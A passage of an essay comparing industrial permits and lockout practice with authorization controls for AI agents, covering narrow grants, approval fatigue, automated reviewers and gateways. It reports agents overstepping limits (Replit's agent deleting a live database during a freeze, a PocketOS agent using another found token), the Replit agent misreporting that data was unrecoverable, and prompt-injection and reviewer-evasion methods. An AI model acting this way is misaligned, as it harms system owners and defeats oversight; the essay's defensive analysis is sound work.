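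| Everything else | Refused, including deletions, changes to other columns and commands typed into a shell |
| Expiry | 15:00 UTC on December 8, 2026, one hour after issue, or when the 500 orders are done |
| Hold point | The grant ends after the trial. Okafor compares 50 of the orders with their postcodes. The remaining 179,500 orders need a fresh grant with a new list |

The permit identifies its target by number because the same name can later refer to a different system. "Production" may be a different server next month, and an address copied into the wrong setting can cause a live database to be treated as disposable, as the developer found in July. The enforcement point has to look up which database a call will reach and compare that database's number with the one on the permit.

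The enforcement point blocks any write to order 501 until Okafor issues another grant, whatever the agent intends. Unlike the line on the Deer Park permit, the hold point therefore works even if whoever does the work forgets it.

Partway through the trial, the agent might notice typing errors in 30 postcodes. Correcting them would be helpful, and an overeager agent would probably try. The call would fail because the grant allows the agent to read postcodes but not change them. Like the fitters with the cracked coupling, the agent would have to report the errors and leave the decision to someone else, in this case Brandt. However, the permit cannot establish whether a region is correct for a particular order, because any of the 12 codes will pass, so Okafor has to check the results.

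Database tools already supply some of these limits. According to Madden, who works for the company that makes Prisma, Prisma 8 checks that a column is missing before adding it and present afterward. It labels every structural change as one of four types, including additive and destructive, and can reject an update that doesn't specify which rows to change. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds the production password from connecting directly, so the agent in this example never receives the password.

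### Writing limits before the work is clear

Okafor could issue this permit because Brandt already knew that the region follows from the postcode. For much of the work agents do, nobody knows that much at the start. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* points out that permissions broad enough for every possible task will often be too broad for any one of them.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues for having a model work out the permissions from the request. Companies gave employees permissions by role because nobody could set them afresh for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can compute its permissions when someone assigns it. This is an advantage over a plant, where somebody has to fill in the form. But a request such as "remove the duplicate orders" doesn't specify which orders are duplicates. Models also make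 mistakes. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and granted others that it never used, some of them sensitive. Telling the model to be stricter would reduce the unneeded permissions but probably cause it to leave out more of the needed ones.

Zhou and Zhang make a more promising proposal: grant limited access for exploration first, let the agent use what it learns to find a plan, and treat any wider access as a separate request. For the orders job, the first grant could permit only reading postcodes. Brandt would then learn how many are unusable before the agent could write anything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises developers to tie permissions to the current task, and advises organizations that deploy agents to require fresh authorization for anything outside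 it.

Exploration can also turn up a plan that needs less authority. Zhou and Zhang observe that a permission may be essential to one plan but unnecessary for the task. They would have the agent look for a plan π that does the job well enough and whose required permissions A(π) fall within the current grant G, or A(π) ⊆ G. The agent would ask for more permissions only if it found no such plan. A small separate table that lists the region for each postcode might serve the warehouse just as well, and the agent could build it without touching "orders".

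Limiting a grant to one task and one target works less well for jobs such as tracing the cause of an outage, where every finding changes the next step. Each new step could need its own grant.

### The cost of asking again

Narrow grants could fail as a safeguard because they generate many permission requests, and people who get too many may stop reading them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people could avoid this by setting rules in advance. Over a simulated day, 113 participants without software backgrounds supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another left the decisions to a model, and a third set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

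The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than approving each action did, and 14.5 points less than the model did. They also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time people spent setting them. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then often said yes when asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133.

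This is evidence against broad standing rules more than against narrow grants. A rule about deleting things covers both the deletion the user wanted and the one they didn't, so "ask me" is a reasonable choice. A grant for one task can separate the two. Filling in 180,000 orders in batches of 100 takes 1,800 calls, but Okafor has to make only two decisions. Zhou and Zhang support reusing an approval this way if each new call stays within what the person approved and the conditions still hold.

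The saving depends on getting the permit right. If the list of 12 codes leaves out a region, the agent will be refused on every order from that region, and Brandt will be tempted to ask for a much wider grant. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate authorization systems, and argues for measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the share of attacks prevented.

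### Hostile text and valid authority

A plant manager would recognize both of those complaints, but not prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a support ticket, and the model treats it as an instruction. A misleading mark on a pipe can confuse a fitter, but he wouldn't mistake a stranger's note inside a pump for a permit. A language model receives both the user's request and the attacker's note as text, and can confuse the two. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI agent closes ticket, drops a production table* describes a security vendor's demonstration in which an agent that was supposed to close a ticket dropped a live database table.

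A narrow grant limits the damage a malicious instruction can do. Customers type in their own postcodes, so one could enter an instruction to delete the table. Even if the model followed it, the enforcement point would block the deletion because the grant doesn't include it. But a customer could also enter an instruction to assign every order to the northern region. The grant would allow this, because every call would come from the right agent and write a permitted value to the right column. Parcels could then go to the wrong depot unless Okafor noticed the pattern in the trial orders.

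The risk grows with the agent's authority. An agent that may pay invoices of up to $5,000 can pay a forged one for $4,900. Uchibeke excludes this kind of harm from the passport's protections because the check examines the action and not the content behind it. The check also evaluates each call separately, so a series of small payments can add up to more than anyone meant to allow.

Zhou and Zhang argue that a system should track where information came from and what its source is entitled to decide. If the user has permitted sending a report to a partner's contact, the system can use a trusted directory to identify that contact as Alice. An instruction in a document to send a copy to Bob would need new authority, which only a person with the right to grant it can provide. CaMeL, one of the systems they describe, separates planning from data processing. It tracks which sources each value depends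 on and checks the values against its policies at each tool call. A permit has no field for the source of a value, since plant staff don't need to check whether someone supplied a valve setting to deceive the fitter.

The grant needs the same protection as the call. *Authorization Architectures* warns that if a model derives the permissions from text, a manipulated prompt can obtain wider permissions than the user intended. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, the researchers supply the permitted actions themselves, and the model can't write or extend them.

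For the orders job, Brandt could remove most of the danger by having ordinary code look up each postcode in a fixed list, so that the model never reads what customers typed. An agent that has to read suppliers' emails to decide which invoices to pay can't avoid hostile text so easily.

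## Who may issue a permit, and how many one person can check

Brandt requests the work on the orders table and Okafor issues the permit, although it would have been quicker for Brandt to do both. Under HSG250, nobody on a plant should issue a permit to themselves. A fitter who wants to finish by lunchtime has a motive to believe that the pump casing is empty, so somebody without that motive has to check the drain valve before signing. For high-hazard work, HSG250 also calls for a second person to see the permit.

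HSG250 recommends requiring a signature only where it adds to safety. An extra signature can do harm, because each person who signs may assume that one of the others has looked at the plant. HSG250 also says the issuer should visit the site at the start of the job to compare the precautions with the form, and at the end to see what state the crew has left the equipment in.

Those visits limit how many permits one person can handle. Suppose an issuer needs 15 minutes to walk to a job, check the isolation and talk to the crew. If ten crews are waiting when the shift starts at 7:00, the last one gets its permit at 9:30, unless the issuer starts signing permits at the desk without visiting the jobs. HSE warns of this overload at the start of a shift, and advises sites to spread permits out or provide more people to authorize them at busy times. After the rush, the issuer still has to keep track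 of every live permit and go back to each job. HSG250 therefore recommends limiting how many live permits one issuer is responsible for.

### The explosion on the Dundee rig

Several people can help issue a permit without any of them checking the work. On July 4, 1998, an explosion killed Richard King and Roland Duffell on the Glomar Arctic IV, an oil exploration rig under repair in harbor at Dundee, Scotland. Davidson (2002), the judge who held the inquiry, describes how it happened.

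The contractor's crew was replacing steel joints inside a brace, a large steel tube low in the rig. They heated the metal with a propane torch before welding it, and the gas bottles stood about 120 feet above them. The previous day, molten metal had burned a hole in the propane hose, and somebody had wrapped the damaged section in welding screen and put a metal plate on top. King turned on the gas at the start of a tea break, about 9 p.m. Propane is heavier than air, so for half an hour it collected along the bottom of the brace. It exploded after the two men returned and apparently tried to light the torch.

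Under the permit system of the rig's operator, Global Marine, the contractor's general foremen were the performing authority. They were supposed to inspect the worksite whenever someone issued or renewed a permit, but nobody had trained them for this. Global Marine's manager in charge of the rig and his deputy didn't inspect the worksites either, and didn't properly understand the work being done there. The manager had learned the permit system from two videos, its documents and two or three trips shadowing a colleague, and he accepted at the inquiry that he hadn't appreciated the system's importance. Global Marine had switched to this system when the rig arrived in Dundee, while most of the crew still came from the previous owner and nobody aboard seemed familiar with it.

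The manager held a master mariner's certificate and had run several other rigs, and Davidson found him intelligent and thoughtful. But he lacked knowledge of this permit system and this job.

Davidson lists more than 20 precautions that might have prevented the deaths, including a gas monitor in the brace and turning the gas off when nobody was using it, so better permits were only one way to save the two men. But an acetylene hose had caught fire in the same brace the day before, and heat had damaged the hose and several cables. An issuer who went down and knew what to look for would have had a good chance of seeing the danger. Every proper check would have taken a long time, though, because the journey was at least five minutes down and much longer back up.

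### Who issues a permit to an agent

An engineer working alone with a coding agent usually requests the job and then approves the agent's calls. Although the agent proposes each call, the engineer is approving work that they asked for and want finished. This seems acceptable for edits to the engineer's own files, but for changes to a production database it is closer to a fitter issuing his own permit.

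Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe stricter rules for agents that help run a cloud provider's network. The engineers, who work at Microsoft, tie every agent to a person. Each call carries a token from whoever delegated the work, the agent's own identity, and the context, such as the incident that it is responding to. The agent's access is whatever all three permit:

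access = U ∩ A ∩ C

U is what the user may do, A is what this agent may do, and C is what the context allows. An agent can therefore never do more than its user, and can usually do much less.

Changing a live system requires stronger authority than reading from it. Agents may query network devices but can't change them directly. An agent that finds a fault can pass the repair to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested. Elevated access for a configuration change lasts at most eight hours. For the riskiest changes to production, several people must approve each operation, and an agent can't start the request.

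Over eight months, the system covered more than 20 agents, more than 60 playbooks and 123 human users. It detected 47 attempts to gain extra privileges and blocked them all, and it wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. It recorded no unauthorized writes, which is roughly what we would expect when agents can't write to the devices. That count would also stay at zero if several people approved a disastrous change without reading it, because their approval would authorize it.

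Requiring several approvers helps only if each one checks the request. Giving them different questions would probably work better, so that one confirms which device the change will reach and another confirms that the network can do without that device. Tying an agent's authorization to a person also means that person must have an active session, which Malik and colleagues acknowledge can leave agents unavailable for incidents after hours.

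Another system leaves the decision to the user but requires the agent to ask at certain points. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) sets out three levels of autonomy for agents that build and run scientific computations on shared computers. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes. At "approve", it acts but needs confirmation for certain steps. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. The default is "approve", which lets the agent edit files in the user's project folders freely. Submitting a computation to the shared computers always needs the user's confirmation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

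Writing outside the project folders also needs approval, because an agent that could edit its own configuration might change its own permissions. Changing them is the closest an agent comes to issuing itself a permit, and a user watching only for deletions could easily miss the change.

A single approval in this system can cover a lot of work. During a reconstruction of black hole images, two runs failed because software packages were missing. The agent diagnosed the fault, rebuilt the packages with the user's approval and resubmitted the computation, and all 55 jobs in the new run succeeded. The user had typed two prompts. Thareja and colleagues haven't moved any kind of action to autopilot, because they want evidence first that it succeeds without human correction. They hadn't yet collected user feedback on this, and most users were the system's developers or collaborators who already knew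 the underlying software.

### What people do with approval prompts

Rules about who may approve an action assume that approvers read what they approve. The acceptance rate for Claude Code prompts was 97% in August 2026, and it was already high earlier in the year, when Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put it at 93%. A high rate alone shows little about whether people read the prompts, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Finding out requires a test that includes known bad commands.

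Anthropic commissioned a study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, a research vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone with a live database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval with its own automated reviewer. Developers at work may well refuse more often, but their refusal rate would have to be several times higher before anyone should rely on them.

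In Yan's experiment, participants who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the request. They took an average of 142 seconds to answer all 18 prompts, or about eight seconds per prompt. So people can catch many bad actions when the prompts are few and in plain language and more than a third of the actions are bad. Catching them is much harder for a developer who sees hundreds of prompts, nearly all of them safe.

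Prompts are also often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. It traces 80 of these to users who let the agent act without asking, and 31 to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files, with some cases in both groups. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. It also warns against taking repeated approvals as a sign of trust, since they may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver.

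Developers who review code carefully or have heard about accidents may not check an agent's actions any more closely than others do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did this, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Among developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice, 70% did this, compared with 43% of those who knew of neither, and the gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

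The survey suggests that the training missing at Dundee would not be enough here, because these developers often understood the risk and approved anyway. However, it relies on self-reports and doesn't show that knowing about accidents makes anyone careless. More encouragingly, people who inspect diffs, the line-by-line lists of what a change adds and removes, less often approved destructive commands or changes to production settings without scrutiny, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check.

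### The load from four agents

Suppose four agents each make 60 state-changing calls an hour, and a person spends 30 seconds on each:

4 × 60 × 30 seconds = 7,200 seconds, or two hours of reviewing every hour

This needs two full-time reviewers working without breaks, and in practice a third, because calls arrive unevenly and two people who are always busy can't clear a backlog. With two reviewers, each would make 120 decisions an hour and pass 50 prompts within 25 minutes. After that many prompts, Anthropic's testers caught about one dangerous command in 20.

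Thirty seconds is also optimistic, because a reviewer can read a command in that time but can't find out which customers own the rows it will delete. At two minutes a call, the same agents would need eight reviewers. At the eight seconds that Yan's participants took, one person could review every call in about half of each hour, and many teams probably manage by reviewing this quickly.

The alternative is to ask people for fewer, larger decisions. Suppose a typical job takes an agent an hour and 60 state-changing calls, reading a permit properly takes five minutes, and each job has two hold points, with somebody spending three minutes at each to check the results so far.

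| What a person approves | Decisions an hour | Time for each | Reviewing time an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state-changing call | 240 | 30 seconds | 120 minutes |
| Each job, before it starts | 4 | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Hold points only | 8 | 3 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Each job and its hold points | 12 | 5 or 3 minutes | 44 minutes |

One reviewer can approve every job and attend every hold point and still have 16 minutes free each hour. Approving only at hold points takes about as long as approving only jobs, but it leaves everything before the first hold point unchecked. Approving jobs takes less time than approving calls as long as the reviewer spends less than 30 minutes on each permit.

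Some evidence suggests that people take the larger decisions more seriously. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The higher rate suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous ones they catch, because some rejections must come from people who simply want the work done another way. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a research system, ACE, that replaces step-by-step prompts with one decision about an abstract plan. It also describes Devin, a commercial coding agent that stops for approval of its plan and again for review of its finished code, rather like a permit issuer who visits at the start and end of a job.

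The saving is safe only if an enforcement point blocks every call outside the permit. The saving is smaller for jobs like tracing an outage, which may need a new grant at every step.

A plant's remedies for overload are fairly easy to apply to agents. If all four agents request permits at 9:00, the last one waits 15 minutes. That is much less of a problem than an idle crew of fitters, though the live system may change in the meantime. Someone can also stagger the start times. Software could enforce HSG250's limit on live permits by blocking Okafor from issuing another grant while too many are open.

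Hold points should go where people want to be asked. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when its instructions were ambiguous.

### Whether a second model counts as a second person

An automated reviewer could handle all 240 calls. In Anthropic's test, one blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, however long the session had lasted. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's use of Codex. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. A second model reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At three stops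 per 720 reviewed actions, our four agents would interrupt a person about once an hour.

OpenAI describes this in its documentation as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox doesn't change, and the second model decides only the requests that would otherwise have gone to a person. So the question is whether the model can replace that person well enough.

Trębacz and colleagues argue for separating the agent that does a task from the reviewer that approves its actions, for the same reason a plant manager would. The agent is under pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle, while the reviewer's only job is to decide whether the action should run. Anthropic goes further and hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also hides the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions.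 The reviewer sees only what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do.

This protects the reviewer from persuasion but also makes it unable to check some facts, much like a permit issuer who never visits the site. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

In Anthropic's test on 52 overreaching actions that Claude had actually attempted, an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of the overeager actions in a set of artificial cases.

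Neither result can rule out mistakes that the agent and its reviewer share. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they would not include an action that looked fine to everybody.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. The same paper also compared the problems that reviewers found. The overlap was 52.2% for reviews by the same model and 37–46% for reviews by different models, so choosing a different model seems to help, but not dramatically.

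Plausible mistakes are the hardest to catch. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. Seven models, including all four from Anthropic, accepted 77–95% of the wrong ones. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. Reviewing code is a different task from stopping a dangerous command, and probably a harder one. But the July accident with the Prisma command was closer to this kind of error, because the command looked harmless and only an address in its arguments was wrong.

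People and models can also miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer let through 116 dangerous commands, of which the human testers had refused only six. If the testers had done as well on these as on the whole set, they would have refused about 16. Adding a tired human reviewer would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

A second model therefore seems better than a person at checking a long stream of calls, but it shouldn't count as the second person on a high-hazard permit. It can have a separate role and doesn't tire, but it may share the agent's assumptions, often can't inspect the target independently, and can't be held accountable for its decision. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands. Using a model from another developer, with its own read-only access to the live system,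 would solve part of the problem.

For the orders job, an automated reviewer could check all 1,800 calls and might notice if every parcel was going to the same region. Okafor would still issue both grants and compare the 50 trial orders with their postcodes.

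## Locks, tags and who holds the key

Plants use padlocks to keep a pump's motor off, because a signed permit doesn't physically do that. The American lockout rule sets out how workers put the padlocks on. Okafor's signature on a grant likewise doesn't physically stop an agent from doing anything.

### Six steps in a fixed order

OSHA requires the same sequence for every machine. For the leaking pump, it would go like this:

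1. Prepare. Before anyone turns the pump off, the fitter who will lock it must know what kinds of energy it contains, how much, and how to control them. Here they are the motor's electricity, the pressure in the pipes and the corrosive liquid.
2. Shut down. Operators stop the pump by its normal procedure, because a careless stop can create new hazards.
3. Isolate. Someone goes to every device that can cut off the energy and operates it, in this case the motor's disconnect switch and the two valves.
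4. Apply the locks. The fitter locks the switch in the off position and the valves closed.
5. Release stored energy. The fitter drains the casing and lets out any remaining pressure. If pressure could build up again, somebody has to keep checking for it.
6. Verify the isolation.

A fitter who drained the casing before closing the valves would soon find it full again.

A disconnect switch isolates a machine by cutting its motor off from the power supply, so a wrong signal can't start it. A stop button doesn't count as isolation because it only sends a signal to a control circuit, and a faulty component or a programming error could still start the motor. OSHA's *The Control of Hazardous Energy* (2008), a manual for its inspectors, excludes push buttons, selector switches and programmable controllers (the small computers that run many machines) as isolation devices.

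### One worker, one lock, one key

Only the people doing the work may apply the locks. Each lock identifies its owner, who keeps the key and removes the lock when the work is done. A special procedure covers removal when the owner has left the site.

The lock also has to be strong enough that removing it without the key takes bolt cutters or something similar. OSHA doesn't accept nylon cable ties as locks. A cable tie can hold a valve shut, but anyone with a pocket knife can cut it.

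If 25 workers each locked the same 100 devices in the kind of overhaul that chemical manufacturers described to OSHA, they would need 2,500 padlocks. With a lockbox, each device needs only one lock, and each worker hangs one padlock on the box that holds the keys, for a total of 125.

Group lockout has to protect each person as well as a personal lock would. One authorized employee takes primary responsibility for a set number of workers and needs a way to tell who is still exposed. Keeping track of people by word of mouth isn't enough. In 2005, the commission that reviews OSHA's citations upheld one against the power company Exelon, ruling that each worker needs a personal device even when the group uses tags.

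### Why a tag needs a second measure

If a valve or switch can't take a lock, the employer may instead use a tag with a warning such as "Do Not Operate". An employer who chooses a tag where a lock would fit has to add other measures. OSHA's *LOTO Tutorial* suggests removing the valve's handle, blocking the switch that controls the machine, or opening a second disconnect.

OSHA asks for more than a tag because one person's mistake can make a tag fail. An operator may not read it, or may think it belongs to an earlier job. At Deer Park, the boilermakers never saw the tag on the railing above them. If someone has also removed the valve's handle, an operator who misses the tag has to find another handle before turning the valve, and will probably wonder why the original is gone. Employers must also teach workers that tags can create a false sense of security.

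The rule doesn't require a lock or tag for minor servicing during production if the work is routine, repetitive and integral to production, and other measures protect the worker effectively. For example, a machinist can switch off a simple drill press at its controls and change the bit, as long as that switch controls all the hazardous energy and nobody else can get to it. The employer has to show that the job meets every condition.

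A job doesn't qualify as minor servicing just because it is done often. Westvaco, a manufacturer, had workers adjust a machine for each new order, three or four times a day, and argued that this was minor servicing. The commission disagreed in 1993 because setting up a machine happens before production, not during it.

### Prompts as tags and refusals as locks

An instruction in an agent's prompt is a tag, because a tool call that violates it will still run. An enforcement point that refuses such a call works as a lock, since the call fails regardless of how the model interprets its instructions.

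Tags are still useful, and agents in the pilot by Qu and colleagues overstepped less when the prompt stated the limits. But where a deletion would be damaging, an instruction needs a second measure, just as a paper tag does. One option is to remove the delete function from the agent's tools, which is like removing a valve's handle. Another is to give the agent a read-only copy of the database, which is like opening a second disconnect.

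Whether a software control works as a lock depends on how much effort the agent would need to get around it. Some controls that look like locks, such as the rule against "git push" commands, are closer to cable ties because the agent can get around them simply by rewording a command.

By OSHA's standard, even a good enforcement point wouldn't count as an isolating device, because it is software and can have errors. The closest equivalent to a disconnect switch is to give the agent no network route to the database and no credential for it. The agent then can't do useful work on the database, so the safeguards on an agent that has to change live data will always depend partly on software. OSHA accepts some control circuits for minor servicing if they are built to protect the worker even when a component fails. An enforcement point can meet a similar standard by refusing every call when it can't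 reach its policy or identify the target.

The exemption for minor servicing also suggests where an agent could work without a new grant each time. Restarting a stuck background job might qualify if it happens daily and the agent's tool can restart jobs but not edit their data. Adding a column to the orders table wouldn't qualify, even if someone did it every week, because it changes the system instead of keeping it running.

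### The code freeze at Replit

On Replit, people describe the software they want and an agent builds it. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was developing for SaaStr, his community for software companies. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the app was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems.

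According to SaaStr, users had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. Afterward, the agent claimed that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin restored it himself. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries returned nothing, but that explanation is no better evidence than the confession Crane published.

The warnings were tags with no lock behind them. Replit used the same database for testing and live data, which SaaStr hadn't realized, so the agent needed write access to live records to do its normal work. SaaStr says nobody could have enforced a freeze on Replit at the time. A twelfth warning might have helped a little, but the agent would still have had write access.

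Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it should never have been possible. He announced better tools for restoring data, a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them, and separate databases for development and production. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying the separation was meant "to prevent this categorically". Replit has since released the planning mode, which the software company Tessl describes on its blog. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze. That doubt seems right, because a freeze must hold even when someone is using the agent in its ordinary mode.

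The separation of databases is much closer to a lock. *Production databases*, in Replit's current documentation, explains that the agent can't modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. The agent's sessions connect to the development database. If the agent adds or removes a column there, the change reaches production only when the user publishes the app. Replit then flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy, and waits for approval.

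That approval is still a weak point. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename when publishing, Replit deletes the data in that column. The protection also covers only Replit's own production databases, and some apps use another company's database through a password the user has stored. Under the old system, a copy of an app kept using the original app's database, and Replit didn't shut down these shared databases until June 2026, almost a year after the accident.

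Such accidents don't require an attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses involving AI agents and similar systems. Of these, 92 involved no adversary, including the Replit case, and 87 of those 92 caused real harm. These figures don't give a failure rate, since near misses seldom become public. Kumar and colleagues also found that an attacker triggers all 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a well-known security benchmark, so an agent could do well on it and still ignore a freeze.

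### A gateway for scientific instruments

The Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, already uses agents on some of its instruments. Du, Yin and colleagues draw on this experience in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (September 2026) to recommend controls for other facilities. They treat the agent as an operator who makes mistakes, and they don't count prompts as safety boundaries.

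The first control gives the agent bounded routines instead of direct access to the hardware. To take an image, the agent calls one function with a location and a step size. Ordinary code then moves the motors, operates the shutter and collects the data in a fixed order. If a value is outside the permitted range, the code rejects the request before it reaches the instrument.

Du and colleagues also propose a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. It would expose only a named list of control values, such as motor positions. The agent could read these values but could change one only if a specific workflow required it. The same limits would apply to any script the agent wrote to connect directly, because the script would run on the agent's side of the gateway. Where possible, credentials would stay with the services that use them.

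The instrument's existing protections would still take precedence. Limits on a motor's range and speed belong in the hardware's own software where possible, and a human operator can override the agent at any time. So if someone misconfigured the gateway and gave the agent too much access, the motor should still stop before it hit the detector.

Similar gateways can protect ordinary software. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes one for agents that run on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many servers. For each call, the gateway identifies the agent and the user, then sends the tool's name and arguments to a policy engine, which decides whether to allow the call. The gateway also logs every call and limits how many an agent can make.

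A gateway can't control an agent that can go around it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes three safeguards against this. A program checks the agent's configuration and reports an error if the agent also has built-in tools that duplicate the gateway's. The agent can run on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The gateway also holds all the passwords and tokens. The agent refers to them by placeholder names, and the gateway substitutes the real credential only after authorizing the call.

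Keeping credentials out of reach is probably the most valuable of the three, because it still works when the others fail. If PocketOS had stored its tokens this way, the agent's search would have found a placeholder, which Railway would have rejected.

### Keeping others out while the agent works

Besides keeping an agent out, software locks can keep everyone else out while one user is working. Suppose a nightly import corrects postcodes in the orders table while the agent is filling in regions. The agent may read an old postcode, then write the wrong region just after the import has corrected that postcode. Both programs have permission to use the table, so no permission check would catch the problem.

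An exclusive lock prevents this by letting only one holder at a time change the table. Everyone else has to wait or is refused. Du and colleagues recommend such a lock for instruments and point out that every route to the instrument has to use the lock, including people's own scripts and control screens.

A partial version of such a lock already exists. Many instruments at the facility run their scans through a queue server, which has a single slot for operations that move the hardware. If an agent tries to move a motor during a scan, the server refuses because the slot is occupied. But the server can't detect an operator moving the motor by hand, or another program that connects to the motor directly. The lock also doesn't check whether a move is a good idea. The tool that connects agents to the server has no approval step, so a person reviews the move only if the agent's own software asks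 first.

If a program crashes while holding an exclusive lock, other programs may wait for it forever. A lease solves this by expiring after a set time unless the holder renews it. But a program can also stall, resume after its lease has run out, and keep writing as if it still held the lock. A fencing token, which is a number that goes up each time the lock passes to a new holder, guards against this. The holder attaches the token to every write, and the database stores the highest number it has received and rejects any write with a lower one.

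| Time | What happens | Highest number seen |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The agent gets a 60-second lease with number 33 and writes 100 regions | 33 |
| 14:00:20 | The agent's software stalls while preparing the next batch | 33 |
| 14:01:00 | The lease expires | 33 |
| 14:01:05 | The import gets a lease with number 34 and corrects some postcodes | 34 |
| 14:01:30 | The agent's software resumes and sends its next batch with number 33; the database refuses it | 34 |

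Without the numbers, the database would have accepted the last batch, including regions based on old postcodes. The database has to do the checking because the agent's software may treat an expired lease as valid. Even with the numbers, if the import had taken the lease but not yet contacted the database, its highest recorded number would have been 33 and the database would still have accepted the batch. Each new holder should therefore register its number with the database before reading anything.

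Agents make long pauses more likely, because a model can take a minute to respond and a person at a hold point can take an hour. In the orders job, the agent should release the lock before Okafor checks the trial orders, then take a new lease and reread the postcodes after the check. Lease expiry needs more care on an instrument, because a motor may still be moving when the lease runs out.

### When the lock protects everyone else

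The pump's motor could injure the fitter who holds the key, so the fitter has every reason to make sure the lock holds and none to take it off early. An agent lacks this incentive because a failed lock can't hurt it, and it may even finish its task sooner without the lock. When the PocketOS agent ran into a credential problem, it looked for another token and used it.

An agent shouldn't control the stored credentials or the settings that define what it may do. It can safely hold a lease on the orders table, which protects its work from interference much as a padlock protects a fitter, as long as a person can revoke the lease.

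Ideally, the people who would suffer if the agent's limits failed would hold the key to those limits. For the orders table, these are mostly the shop's customers, who can't hold it, so Okafor holds it for them. This protects them less than a padlock protects a fitter, because Okafor won't get hurt and may be under pressure to let the agent finish by Friday.

Several parts of lockout still work after this reversal, though some need changing:

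| Part of lockout | With an agent |
|---|---|
| The lock goes on the disconnect switch and not the stop button | Keep: put the refusal in the database or a gateway, and not in the prompt |
| The people doing the work apply the locks | Reverse: the owner of the live system sets the limits before the agent starts |
| Each lock identifies its owner | Keep: a refusal should show whose limit it is, so that the engineer knows whom to ask |
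| A lock stays on until someone removes it | Keep for the agent's limits, but let locks that keep others out expire |
| Workers release stored energy after locking | Keep: stop queued jobs and commands that are already running |

Operations already in progress are software's equivalent of stored energy, and they are easy to forget. If Okafor revokes an agent's credential, a deletion that has already started may still finish. Du and colleagues warn that a request may have gone through even if no reply came back, and that software shouldn't report a job as canceled until it has confirmation.

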